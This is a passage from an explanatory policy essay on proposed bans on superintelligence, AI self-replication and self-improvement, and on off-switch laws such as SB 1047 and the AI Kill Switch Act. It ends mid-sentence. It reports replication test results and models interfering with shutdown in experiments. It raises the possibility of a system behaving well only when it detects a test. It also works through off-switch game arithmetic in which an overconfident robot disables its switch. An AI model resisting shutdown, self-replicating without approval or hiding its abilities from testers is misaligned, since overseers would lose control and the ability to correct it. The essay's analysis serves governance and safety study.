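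A regulator would at least make someone responsible for deciding. The developer would submit evidence, officials would accept or reject it, and a court could review their reasons. Tegmark argued for a similar system, modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in a debate with Dean Ball hosted by the podcaster Liron Shapira. However, officials depend on companies for information and sometimes later for jobs, and a president can appoint an agency head who has already made up his mind. An agency can also stall, as the US Federal Election Commission did for much of 2019 and 2020, when it couldn't decide cases because it had too few members for a quorum.

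A regulator seems the most practical choice, but a finding by a few officials is not a broad scientific consensus. A legislature that relied on such a finding would replace the Statement's condition with a weaker but workable one.

### What "strong public buy-in" could mean

A superintelligence could affect everyone, but the institute polled only Americans. If the relevant public is the whole world, no existing procedure could measure its consent. If it is only the public of the developer's country, those citizens would accept a risk on behalf of every other country.

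Polls are quick to run but unreliable as a legal trigger. In 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found slightly less support for an AI pause than an earlier YouGov survey had, and thought its more neutral wording might explain the difference. It also estimated that 72% of American adults worried little or not at all about AI in everyday life. "Strong" buy-in could mean that many people agree or that those who agree care about the issue, and an ordinary poll mainly measures how many agree.

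Companies would have a strong reason to try to sway public opinion. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the Statement, remembers colleagues there saying they needed "to sell the public on AGI" (artificial general intelligence) so that people would let them build it. A company might also cite its sales as evidence of public support, but using a chatbot to look things up is not consent to the development of superintelligence. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 51% of Americans had used AI to research topics that interested them, up from 37% a year earlier.

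A vote in parliament has clearer authority, and voters can later remove the people who cast it. But in the US Senate a minority of 41 could normally block the vote, and a well-funded lobby might win it by a narrow margin that few would call strong. A legislature can also usually repeal its own laws, so a condition in an ordinary statute would not stop a later majority from ending the ban without any public support.

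A referendum would put the question to voters directly. The United States has no national referendum, but Switzerland held one on genetically modified crops in 2005, and 55.7% of voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing them commercially. A national research programme reported in 2012 that it had found no evidence that such crops harmed health or the environment. Parliament has nevertheless extended the moratorium several times, partly because many farmers and consumers still don't want the crops. Scientific agreement can therefore come long before public consent, and a ban that requires both would stay in place until the public consents.

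### The recombinant-DNA pause of 1974

In July 1974 eleven American scientists, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, published a letter about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They asked colleagues everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would put DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause tumours, into bacteria that might infect people. No law backed the request, but as far as anyone knows every laboratory complied.

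About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar the following February. They sorted experiments by estimated risk rather than trying to agree that the technique was safe. They matched each level of risk with precautions, from ordinary good laboratory practice to sealed facilities. For the riskier work they also wanted bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and they kept the most dangerous experiments off limits. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned the scheme into guidelines and could withdraw funding from institutions that ignored them.

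The pause held partly because few laboratories could do the work and their leaders knew one another. The people who asked for it were also giving up their own experiments. There was little commercial pressure, since Genentech, the first company built on the technique, was founded only in 1976. The pause also lasted only about seven months, so nobody lost much by waiting.

The participants at Asilomar did not ask for the public's consent. In the summer of 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It appointed a panel of residents, who heard evidence for several months and recommended allowing the work with some extra safeguards. The council accepted the recommendation in February 1977. This may be the most promising procedure for public buy-in, because the residents had time to learn about the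 subject and their work led to a decision. But the decision applied to only one city, and the scientists could have moved their experiments elsewhere.

### The gene-editing statement of 2015

The closest precedent for the Statement's wording comes from an international summit on human gene editing in Washington in December 2015. David Baltimore, who had signed Berg's letter, chaired the organising committee. The committee said that laboratory research could continue, but that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate.

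In November 2018 He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Neither condition was close to being met. Other scientists condemned him, and in 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

Gene editing was cheap by 2018, and one ambitious scientist could do it quietly with the help of a fertility clinic. The summit had no power over him or his funding, and the first person to succeed could expect to be famous. The conditions had also become less clear, because no one was responsible for declaring whether they had been met. Anyone looking for permission could find some in the US national academies' 2017 conclusion that trials might be permissible for serious diseases under strict oversight, which did not make societal consensus a precondition. They could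 also find some in a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, in which 60% of Americans thought it appropriate to edit a baby's genes to reduce the lifetime risk of serious disease.

The 2015 statement failed only in part. China tightened its law, and few scientists, if any, rushed to imitate He's experiment. A norm against gene-edited babies can survive one breach because the harm falls on a few children, but those who want to ban superintelligence believe the world would not get a chance to recover from a breach.

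Superintelligence has something in common with both cases. As in 1974, only a few organisations can attempt the work, because training a leading model takes so much money and so many chips, and the data centres are hard to hide. But those organisations have strong commercial reasons to continue, and the cost of reaching a given level of ability keeps falling. A ban might be enforceable for some years and then become as hard to police as gene editing.

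### Could the ban end, and would rivals obey it?

Ball, who helped write the White House's AI Action Plan, made the most influential criticisms of the Statement. He said he would have kept quiet if it had asked for superintelligence never to be built. He worried about a ban "until proven safe" because he could not see how existing research would continue under it. One reader of Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever met such criteria, and suspected they were an excuse to stop AI more or less forever.

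Kokotajlo replied that the drafters had probably meant the condition as a concession to people like Ball. Mowshowitz agreed and said that any reasonable version of the policy would hardly affect AI development for the next few years, since the critics did not expect superintelligence so soon. This answer is less convincing now, because Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in 2026 that "superintelligence is arriving", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. If he is right, the ban would stop work already under way. The replies also don't show how the ban would end. Russell's comparison with ordinary safety requirements comes closest to doing so, but only if someone writes down the requirements.

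Ball also asked how anyone could prove a superintelligence safe without first building it. According to the Marketing AI Institute, he concluded that a ban would require an officially approved institution to develop superintelligence. He feared this body would have almost unchecked power. Another participant, whom Mowshowitz names only as Simeon, answered that societies already ban unsafe technologies without centralising power, and that developers can demonstrate safety beforehand. The blogger Scott Alexander defended agreeing on the goal first and working out the plan later, and asked why even Ball's version would be worse than doing nothing.

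The disagreement is about whether tests of weaker systems can show how a much stronger one would behave. Aircraft makers learn from models in wind tunnels, and drug companies start with small doses. If AI works the same way, researchers could gather most of the evidence without breaking the ban. But if a superintelligence might behave well only because it recognised that it was being tested, the crucial evidence would have to come from building one, which the ban forbids. Ball would then be right that the condition is impossible to meet, but his argument would also be a strong reason not to build the system.

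Other critics expect a ban to stop only careful developers. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* predicts that research would move to China, North Korea, Iran or criminal groups if the West imposed one. Tristan Harris, who signed the Statement, answered this objection much as Aguirre later did in New Orleans, by saying that nobody wins such a race. As evidence that the United States and China can cooperate, he pointed to the agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to keep AI out of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But both sides gave up little in that agreement, because neither wanted to hand over those decisions anyway. Forgoing superintelligence would mean giving up what many people in both countries regard as a decisive advantage.

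Miotti of ControlAI accepts that a national ban would not be enough. He wants the United States and its allies to combine a ban with international agreements and a policy of deterring any country that tries to build superintelligence. This answers the objection better than an appeal to shared interests, but it works only if governments can check one another's data centres. Zeng's and Xue's support shows that some prominent Chinese experts share the concern, though neither can commit Beijing to inspections.

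## Bans on self-replication and autonomous self-improvement

Self-replication and autonomous self-improvement are closer to existing technology than superintelligence, which nobody has built yet. Researchers already test models for some of the skills that replication requires, and Anthropic, a leading AI company, publishes figures on how much of its research its own models do. A ban on either capability could therefore apply to products already on sale.

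Campaigners want to limit self-improvement partly to stop superintelligence early, because a system that can design better successors might be the quickest route to it. The list of precursors in Sanders and Casar's bill follows similar reasoning.

### From the Beijing statement to the Global Call

The Asilomar AI Principles of 2017 allowed self-improving or self-replicating systems if safeguards kept them under meaningful human control, according to the Rutgers AI Ethics Lab. The scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 wanted a ban instead. The list of participants in *International Dialogues on AI Safety* shows that Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao both signed the Beijing statement.

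The first of the statement's five red lines covered self-replication and self-improvement. The others covered seeking undue power, helping people design weapons of mass destruction, autonomously carrying out seriously damaging cyberattacks, and consistently misleading designers or regulators about any of these. The red line on deception protects the other four, since a test for self-replication would be worthless if a model could hide that ability.

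The scientists also proposed enforcing the lines through matching national rules, checked by an international audit. Countries that failed, and therefore their companies, would lose access to global markets. Under the IDAIS text, developers would have to show that their systems would not cross a line, through tests, "quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs". Nobody can yet prove this about a large language model, so in practice developers would rely on tests.

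*Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that on the second day the scientists presented their proposal to senior Chinese officials, who expressed enthusiasm. Their enthusiasm commits the government to very little, but at least one official Chinese body shares the concern. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes TC260, the country's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI, as writing that AI already shows a "self-accelerating trend" that includes recursive self-improvement.

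The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* followed in September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, run the campaign. The Call asks governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed. Signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's chief information security officer Jason Clinton and the Chinese developer Z.ai, whereas the 2026 Declaration's organisers kept the AI industry out.

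A ban on self-replication appears only as an example in the campaign's answers to common questions, so those signatures do not commit anyone to it. The organisers state that they endorse no specific red line. They want scientists and diplomats to work out the definitions.

Judging by the campaign's own record, which runs to about mid-2026, governments have not agreed on anything of the kind. The organisers had hoped that states would endorse some initial red lines at a summit in India in February, but the record includes no endorsement. The campaign held a workshop in Delhi during the summit, one of six in five countries, and reports contact with diplomats from more than twenty countries.

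Even if the organisers' plan for the end of 2026 succeeded, it would miss their deadline. They suggested either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by willing governments launching them. Either would only begin talks on a treaty, whereas the Call is for a finished agreement with enforcement in place.

### How the wordings differ

The texts disagree about whether human approval makes self-replication or self-improvement acceptable. For example, the *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (July 2026), which covers nuclear weapons and AI, would forbid fully automated recursive self-improvement unless someone can monitor and halt it.

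| Text | What it would forbid | When it would allow an exception |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement | A system "able to copy or improve itself" | With explicit human approval and assistance |
| Global Call (example only) | Developing or deploying a system "capable of" replicating or significantly improving itself | With explicit human authorisation |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration | A system "designed so that" it can self-replicate or autonomously self-improve | Never |
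| Rome Declaration | Starting or permitting fully automated recursive self-improvement | With the means to monitor and halt it |

The Beijing text requires human assistance as well as approval. Read literally, it would forbid an agent from copying itself without human help, even if it had permission. The Global Call's version drops the assistance requirement, so permission would be enough. It also covers only "significant" improvement, so an agent could correct a line in its own instructions without permission, but the organisers do not say how to measure significance.

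*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* makes no exception for approval. The word "autonomously" limits only the ban on self-improvement, so a system built to copy itself on its operator's orders would still breach the declaration. The Future of Life Institute's poll had narrowed the self-replication clause to what the developer intended, whereas The Mainstream (2026) described a prohibition on architectures "capable of" self-replication. Laws based on these two versions would differ.

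The Rome text is the clearest about whom it binds. Under it, no organisation should start such a process and no government should permit one. An inspector could also check, before the process began, whether monitoring and a means of halting it were in place.

### One coding agent under three readings

Lawmakers could forbid systems meant to replicate themselves (the intent reading), systems able to do so (the ability reading), or replication that nobody has approved (the approval reading). The same product can be legal under one reading and illegal under another.

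Suppose a company uses a coding agent, a program in which a language model writes software and runs commands. The agent can rent servers and start other agents. An engineer asks it to test how a new website handles heavy traffic and lets it rent up to ten servers. It rents ten and starts a helper agent on each.

Whether the helpers are copies depends on where the model runs. If it runs only on the developer's servers, each helper sends its requests there, and the developer can stop them all by shutting off access. If the model is open-weight, the agent can put the parameters on every rented server, and each helper can keep running when the original stops. Only the open-weight case is full self-replication, although the company might pay about the same for servers in both cases.

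Under the intent reading, both versions are legal because the developer built a programming tool, and the developer's plans mention parallel work but not reproduction. To prove otherwise, an inspector would need internal documents or staff testimony. A competitor that advertised an identical product as "self-copying" would break the rule, though its product would be no more dangerous.

If the ban covers the ability to self-replicate, the agent could be illegal before the engineer gave it any task. It would be illegal if it could complete every step of self-replication, the first of which is obtaining its own parameters. An open-weight model's parameters are already public, so the ban would restrict these models most. Whether a model on the developer's own servers could obtain its parameters depends partly on how well the developer protects them, so a regulator would have to inspect the company's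 computer security as well as the model.

If the ban covers only unapproved copying, an agent whose engineer approved ten helper copies breaks it by starting an eleventh. Server logs would usually show the breach. But if the company had told the agent to use whatever servers it needed, the agent could rent a thousand and arguably have permission. A helper might also start its own helpers without the engineer's knowledge. A workable rule would probably require each approval to set an end date and a maximum number of copies, including those started by other copies.

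The approval reading also applies to self-improvement. The engineer could legally let the agent retrain its model on a set of past mistakes, but the agent would break the rule if it then started a second round of training without asking. Under the ability reading, the agent would be illegal before either round because it is capable of retraining its model.

### What replication tests measure

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, measures how well models perform the separate tasks involved in self-replication in controlled environments. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 reported that success rates on some of these tasks had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years. The institute cautioned that success in a simplified test does not mean a model could replicate under real conditions.

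A score of 60% on separate tasks is difficult to turn into a chance of complete replication. Suppose replication took five steps and a model had a 60% chance at each. If it got one attempt per step, its chance of completing all five would be

0.6^5 ≈ 0.08, or 8%.

With three attempts per step, the chance of passing each one would be 1 − 0.4^3, or about 94%, and the chance of completing all five would be

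0.936^5 ≈ 0.72, or 72%.

Both calculations assume that each attempt is independent and that a failed attempt alerts nobody. Outside the laboratory, a cloud company might notice the first failure and close the account. A law based on such tests would have to specify the tasks, the number of attempts and the pass mark, and a small adjustment to any of them could change whether a model was legal.

Pan and colleagues at Fudan University had claimed a stronger result in December 2024, in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They told two open-weight models to copy themselves, and the models succeeded in 50% and 90% of trials. But the models started on a machine that already held their parameters, so they did not have to obtain the machine or the parameters. The experiment shows that a model can copy and start files it has access to, not that it can spread across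 the internet.

These evaluations mostly measure what a model can do when told to try. They are relevant to a ban on the ability to self-replicate, but they don't show whether a model would copy itself unprompted. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cites expert forecasts, published by Google DeepMind in 2024, of when models might manage the whole process. The earliest date was late 2025, and the median was 2027.

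### How much AI already contributes to AI research

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, though people still supervised the work. Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led each piece of work, so the exact percentage may be inexact, but rating errors probably don't explain such a large rise.

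METR is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it examined internal data for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times, according to passages that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

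The main published evidence is an index that Anthropic compiles from benchmark scores, including those of models it has not released. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with great uncertainty. On that estimate, if Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the earlier rate without the use of AI.

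Employees reported much larger effects. In informal polls, those who used the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considered the polls very weak evidence. Even if the employees were right, the company as a whole could still be only twice as fast. Suppose AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest, such as waiting for experiments to finish, unchanged. The overall gain would be

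1 / (0.45 + 0.55/12) ≈ 2.

Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to verify, but said revealing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. His full reply appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

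METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to models and free use of them, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. In a May review, METR (2026) also found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR's judgement therefore deserves some trust, but a regulator could not base a penalty on evidence that nobody else may see.

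### Whether the process sustains itself

Faster research is not necessarily a self-sustaining loop. In such a loop, each gain in ability speeds up research enough to produce another gain at least as large. Suppose that one step forward leads, through better AI researchers, to r further steps, and each of those to r more. The total is

1 + r + r² + r³ + …

If r is one half, the total approaches two steps and the effect fades, but if r is 1 or more, the total has no limit. METR's estimate of a doubling doesn't determine r, because it measures how fast Anthropic is moving now, not how much each new model adds to the speed of the next.

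Some evidence so far points against a loop. Anthropic told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people rather than working alone. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. Other causes may also explain part of the acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Such a method can speed up progress whether people or machines invented it. METR also thought that causes other than AI assistance had played a large role in late 2025.

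In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written before METR's report, Benjamin Todd judged that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. He suggested that an unusually large increase in training compute might explain the strength of Anthropic's Mythos model. METR's later finding on compute weakens that explanation for Anthropic's progress as a whole. But METR also warned that its index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

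However, METR saw no significant shortage of ideas, compute or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident about this, because its view of possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and saw no redacted material. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. The published evidence supports the claim that AI has become a powerful research tool, but does not establish that the acceleration will compound.

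### Where tool use ends

For decades, programmers have used a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, to build its own next version. Hardly anyone would want to ban that, because people write the new version. At the other extreme, a system would develop its own successor with no human involvement. Anthropic's use of Claude falls somewhere between the two.

A ban that applied only to fully autonomous self-improvement would be easy to avoid, because a company could automate everything and have one employee approve each new model without reading the results. But banning any self-improvement would cover far too much, since an agent that writes down its mistakes and reads the notes before its next task has improved itself in a small way.

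The share of research that AI leads is a poor basis for a limit. Nothing obvious changes between 26% and 50%, and a company could lower its figure by naming a human leader for each project on paper. A better test might be whether a named person decides to start each large training run and has enough information and time to refuse. A frontier training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks and leaves records that an inspector can read. This rule would miss improvements that need less computing, such as better instructions or brief extra training. It would also weaken as AI designed more of the experiments, because the named person would increasingly have to approve work that nobody on the staff fully understood.

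### Would a ban on ability outlaw existing models?

A developer could not leave out the skills behind self-replication, because customers pay for the same skills in a coding agent. If current models already pass more than half of some replication tests, a strict ban on the ability to self-replicate might require companies to withdraw them or make them worse at ordinary work. Nobody could withdraw the open-weight models that people have already downloaded. The EU's AI Act avoids this difficulty by treating self-replication as a risk for developers to assess rather than banning the ability.

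Some supporters of a ban would accept that result. They could argue that a model that can copy itself against its operator's wishes should not stay on sale just because it is popular. MIRI would probably have little reason to object, since it wants an international halt to frontier AI development on the path to superintelligence. The Beijing scientists had hoped to avoid the choice, and asked for reliable tests before there was "a meaningful risk" of any system crossing a line. That would have been easier in 2024, when models were much weaker.

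An alternative is to ban the act of self-replication but not the ability. Companies could keep their products, and investigators would look for unauthorised copies. The penalty would have to fall on the operator or developer, and might come too late if the copies had already spread beyond anyone's control. For self-improvement, the Rome text partly addresses this problem by forbidding organisations to start the process without the means to stop it. An inspector can enforce that rule before any harm occurs.

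Another option is to require approval, as the Beijing statement does. The World Economic Forum (2025) likewise gave "unauthorized self-replication" as an example of a red line. An approval requirement suits a company that wants to keep control of its agents, but it does little to stop someone who runs an open-weight model and wants it to spread, because that person would approve every copy. A law would have to specify who can give approval and for what purposes, and would then start to resemble a licensing system.

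A measured threshold would allow weak systems and restrict strong ones. Anthropic's safety policy includes one. According to Cotra, the company will treat progress as dramatically accelerated once it is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, provided that automation plausibly explains the change. Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. The best published measurement, in METR's report, has a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so it doesn't establish whether the threshold has been met.

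Another dispute is whether the models that Anthropic had in July had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that they had, though it agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from them was low. McCandlish has promised a report on where Anthropic stands against its policy. Under a statute, a regulator would have to decide whether a model had crossed the threshold, with access to the data that Anthropic redacted. Given the width of the interval, it would be safer for a threshold to trigger an inspection or a duty to seek approval than to make a model illegal.

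## Off-switch requirements and the ban on resisting shutdown

Unauthorised copying and unapproved training do less harm if somebody can stop the system in time. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* therefore demands that operators be able to shut down powerful systems promptly, and separately forbids designs that can resist shutdown. American legislators have twice tried to require an off-switch by law, in a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 and in a federal bill introduced in July 2026. The drafters had to decide what should stop and who should stop it.

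### What "promptly shut down" could mean

A powerful AI system runs on many computers at once, so unplugging one machine would not shut it down, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). A shutdown order could apply to one instance (a single running copy of the model), every instance, a training run or a whole data centre.

| What has to stop | Who holds the switch | A plausible meaning of "promptly" | What else stops |
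|---|---|---|---|
| One instance | The user or the company running it | Seconds | The task in progress |
| All instances of a model | The developer and any cloud company that hosts the model | Minutes | Every product that depends on the model |
| A training run | The developer | Minutes | Nothing outside the company |
| A data centre | Its owner | Minutes in an emergency, otherwise hours | All other work in the building |

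Companies already sell off-switches for single instances, and the EU's AI Act will require a stop function on high-risk systems. Salesforce's subsidiary MuleSoft sells Agent Kill Switch, which lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company's account. It also blocks the passwords and keys the agent needs. MuleSoft says the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. But if the agent has already started an ordinary program on a rented server, that program keeps running after the agent stops, and the operator has to find and end it separately.

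A developer that runs a model only on its own servers can stop every instance by refusing all requests. But this could disrupt customers who have built a call centre or a hospital's record-keeping around the model. They could switch to an earlier version if the developer has kept one running and it doesn't have the fault that prompted the shutdown.

A training run is easier to stop. Developers save their progress regularly, so they lose only the work since the last save, and the main cost is idle equipment. Meta used up to 16,000 chips to train Llama 3.1 405B. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, leaving them idle would cost

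16,000 × $2 × 24 = $768,000 a day.

But a developer can also resume a saved run easily, so a law would need to specify who may authorise a restart.

Cutting the power to a data centre stops an AI system running there even if the software controls have failed. But it also stops other customers' work and doesn't affect copies of the system elsewhere. An owner who can isolate one customer's machines avoids most of the disruption to the others.

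How quickly people must act also depends on how fast the system acts. Axios reports that a new OpenAI rule requires staff who receive an alert about an agent to pause it unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That is quick for a human team, but an agent that takes one action every two seconds could take 900 in that time, and a thousand such agents could take 900,000.

None of these switches can recall an open-weight model, because other people's copies run on machines the developer cannot reach. An authority would have to find every operator, including those abroad.

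In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed building the control into advanced chips, which would run only with a valid licence. Withdrawing the licence would stop any model running on them, whoever had published it. The think tank acknowledged that existing versions of the technology would need protection against sophisticated tampering, and that countries with access to such chips would have to coordinate to make sure every chip had the mechanism. Older chips would still work without a licence. Whoever issued the licences would gain enormous power over other people's computing, which may be a stronger objection than the technical ones.

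### Why the switch comes with a ban on resisting it

An off-switch is useful only if the system does not interfere with it. Alan Turing suggested in a 1951 radio talk that people might keep thinking machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that self-preservation would help a machine achieve most goals, because a machine that is off cannot finish its task. A machine could therefore try to preserve itself without a fear of death or a survival instinct.

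In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) modelled this argument mathematically and asked what kind of machine would leave its off-switch working. In the model, a robot is considering an action but doesn't know exactly how much the action is worth to a human. It can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off. The robot aims for the best result for the human, and switching off has a value of zero.

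Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The robot's choices have these expected values:

- Act at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- Switch itself off: 0
- Wait for a human who judges correctly: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is best because the human allows the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad. This is true even when the robot is fairly confident. With a 95% chance of +10 and a 5% chance of −20, acting at once is worth 8.5 and waiting is worth 9.5. But the advantage of waiting has fallen from 6 to 1, and it disappears when the robot is certain.

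Now suppose that the robot is certain the action is worth +10, and that the human makes the wrong decision 30% of the time. Acting at once is worth 10. Waiting is worth

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

The robot calculates that it would lose 3 by deferring to the human, so it would do better to disable the switch. If the robot is certain but wrong, it will carry out a harmful action that the human would probably have stopped. More generally, a robot that is certain of the human's preferences should defer only to a human who never errs.

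A robot that is uncertain can tolerate some human error. In the original example, with the same 30% error rate, waiting is worth

0.6 × 0.7 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.3 × (−20) = 1.8,

which is still better than switching off. Waiting stops being the best choice only when the human errs more than three times in seven, or about 43% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that some people should not have the switch at all, such as a toddler travelling alone in a self-driving car.

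Making machines as uncertain as possible about what people want would make them less useful. In the model, this loss of usefulness grows as the machine has more actions to choose from. A company that sells agents for unattended work also has a commercial reason to make them ask for human input less often.

This explains why a declaration would pair the off-switch with a ban on resisting it. It also shows that the Declaration's ban would miss some systems that resist shutdown if it covered only abilities that developers intend. A developer could train an overconfident system to pursue a fixed goal without meaning it to resist shutdown, so a regulator would have to examine how the finished system behaves.

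### The limits of the model

The off-switch game models a single decision involving one human and a machine that aims to benefit that human. Nobody yet knows how to give a real system that aim reliably. A system rewarded in training for finishing tasks might be very uncertain about human preferences and still have no reason to wait for a human's decision.

The human is also the machine's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a machine with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needed from them and then decide for itself whether to act.

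Their treatment of human error is optimistic too. My 30% error rate above applied equally to good and bad actions, but in their main calculations the human errs mostly when little is at stake. People judging the plans of a system much cleverer than they are could make their worst mistakes on the most important decisions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the original assumptions about belief and error typically unrealistic and works out the robot's best choice for any pattern of belief or error. The idea that uncertainty encourages deference is still useful, but the model cannot predict how often a commercial AI system would resist shutdown.

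### Evidence from tests

*The Law of Stop*, a review published in September 2026, reports that several studies have found AI models sometimes interfere with shutdown in controlled experiments. It also notes that the situations are artificial, that models often suspect they are being tested, and that nobody knows how often this happens in ordinary use.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accepts that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations, but questions how much follows from this. It argues that most of the results for twelve of the models in one prominent experiment could count as evidence against widespread resistance. It also distinguishes the claim that systems resist in tests from the much stronger claim that their resistance would lead to catastrophe. The evidence justifies testing systems before release, but is not enough to estimate the chance of a disaster.

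A ban would need a test that a regulator could repeat. *ShutdownMod* (October 2026) describes one that developers could use to screen agents before deployment. It examined seven recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and several open-weight models, on software tasks and records of real programming work. It also checked how easily a model could recognise the test. A law would still need a pass mark, and a requirement of no resistance might be impossible to verify, since a thousand successful trials cannot rule out a failure in the next one.

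### California's SB 1047

The California Legislature passed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) in late August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, at a cost of more than $100 million in cloud computing. It also covered some expensive modifications of those models. Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, would have fallen below the main threshold.

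Before starting to train such a model, a developer had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". This meant stopping the training, the model and all derived versions that the developer controlled. The bill did not define "promptly". The developer also had to write down the conditions under which it would carry out a shutdown and publish the document with any sensitive passages removed. When it carried out a shutdown, it had to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

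The owners of large computing clusters had a similar duty. If a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the owner had to be able to shut down that customer's resources. Other customers could continue working. The rule applied to clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations a second. A cluster running at that speed would take nearly 12 days to perform 10^26 operations.

Under the bill, the developer wrote its own conditions for a shutdown and decided when they applied. The bill named no event that would trigger one, and no official could order one directly. California's attorney general could sue a company that broke the rules and ask a court for an order. Fines could reach 10% of the model's training cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a model that cost $100 million to train. But those fines applied only if the violation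 caused harm or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that had no switch but had caused no harm would probably have faced a court order rather than a fine.

The shutdown duty alarmed people who worked on open-weight models. Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote in August 2024 that programmers would hesitate to build on models that someone else could switch off. By then the sponsors had limited the duty to copies under the developer's control, which largely answered her objection. But the limit also meant the bill provided no way to stop a dangerous model after publication.

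Newsom objected that the bill regulated models by size and cost rather than by how people used them. He thought it could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. His objection is a good reason to add rules for risky uses, but a weak reason to leave the largest models unregulated.

### The federal AI Kill Switch Act

SB 1047 required an off-switch but gave the government no kill-switch power. The *AI Kill Switch Act* would require an off-switch and give the government that power. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. British legislators have also proposed a kill-switch power.

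The bill covers a system only if its development used more than $100 million of computing power at US cloud prices, and the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A company could train an extremely powerful model and remain exempt as long as it kept the model for internal use. A new product could also remain exempt until the year after it had earned enough. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions every year and could close some of these gaps.

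Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering requests, cut off all users or particular accounts, and shut the system down. The department would write the detailed rules within 90 days and consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a system, disabling one ability or moving customers to an earlier version. Unlike SB 1047, the bill does not mention stopping a training run.

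The secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that one of these events had occurred outside structured testing:

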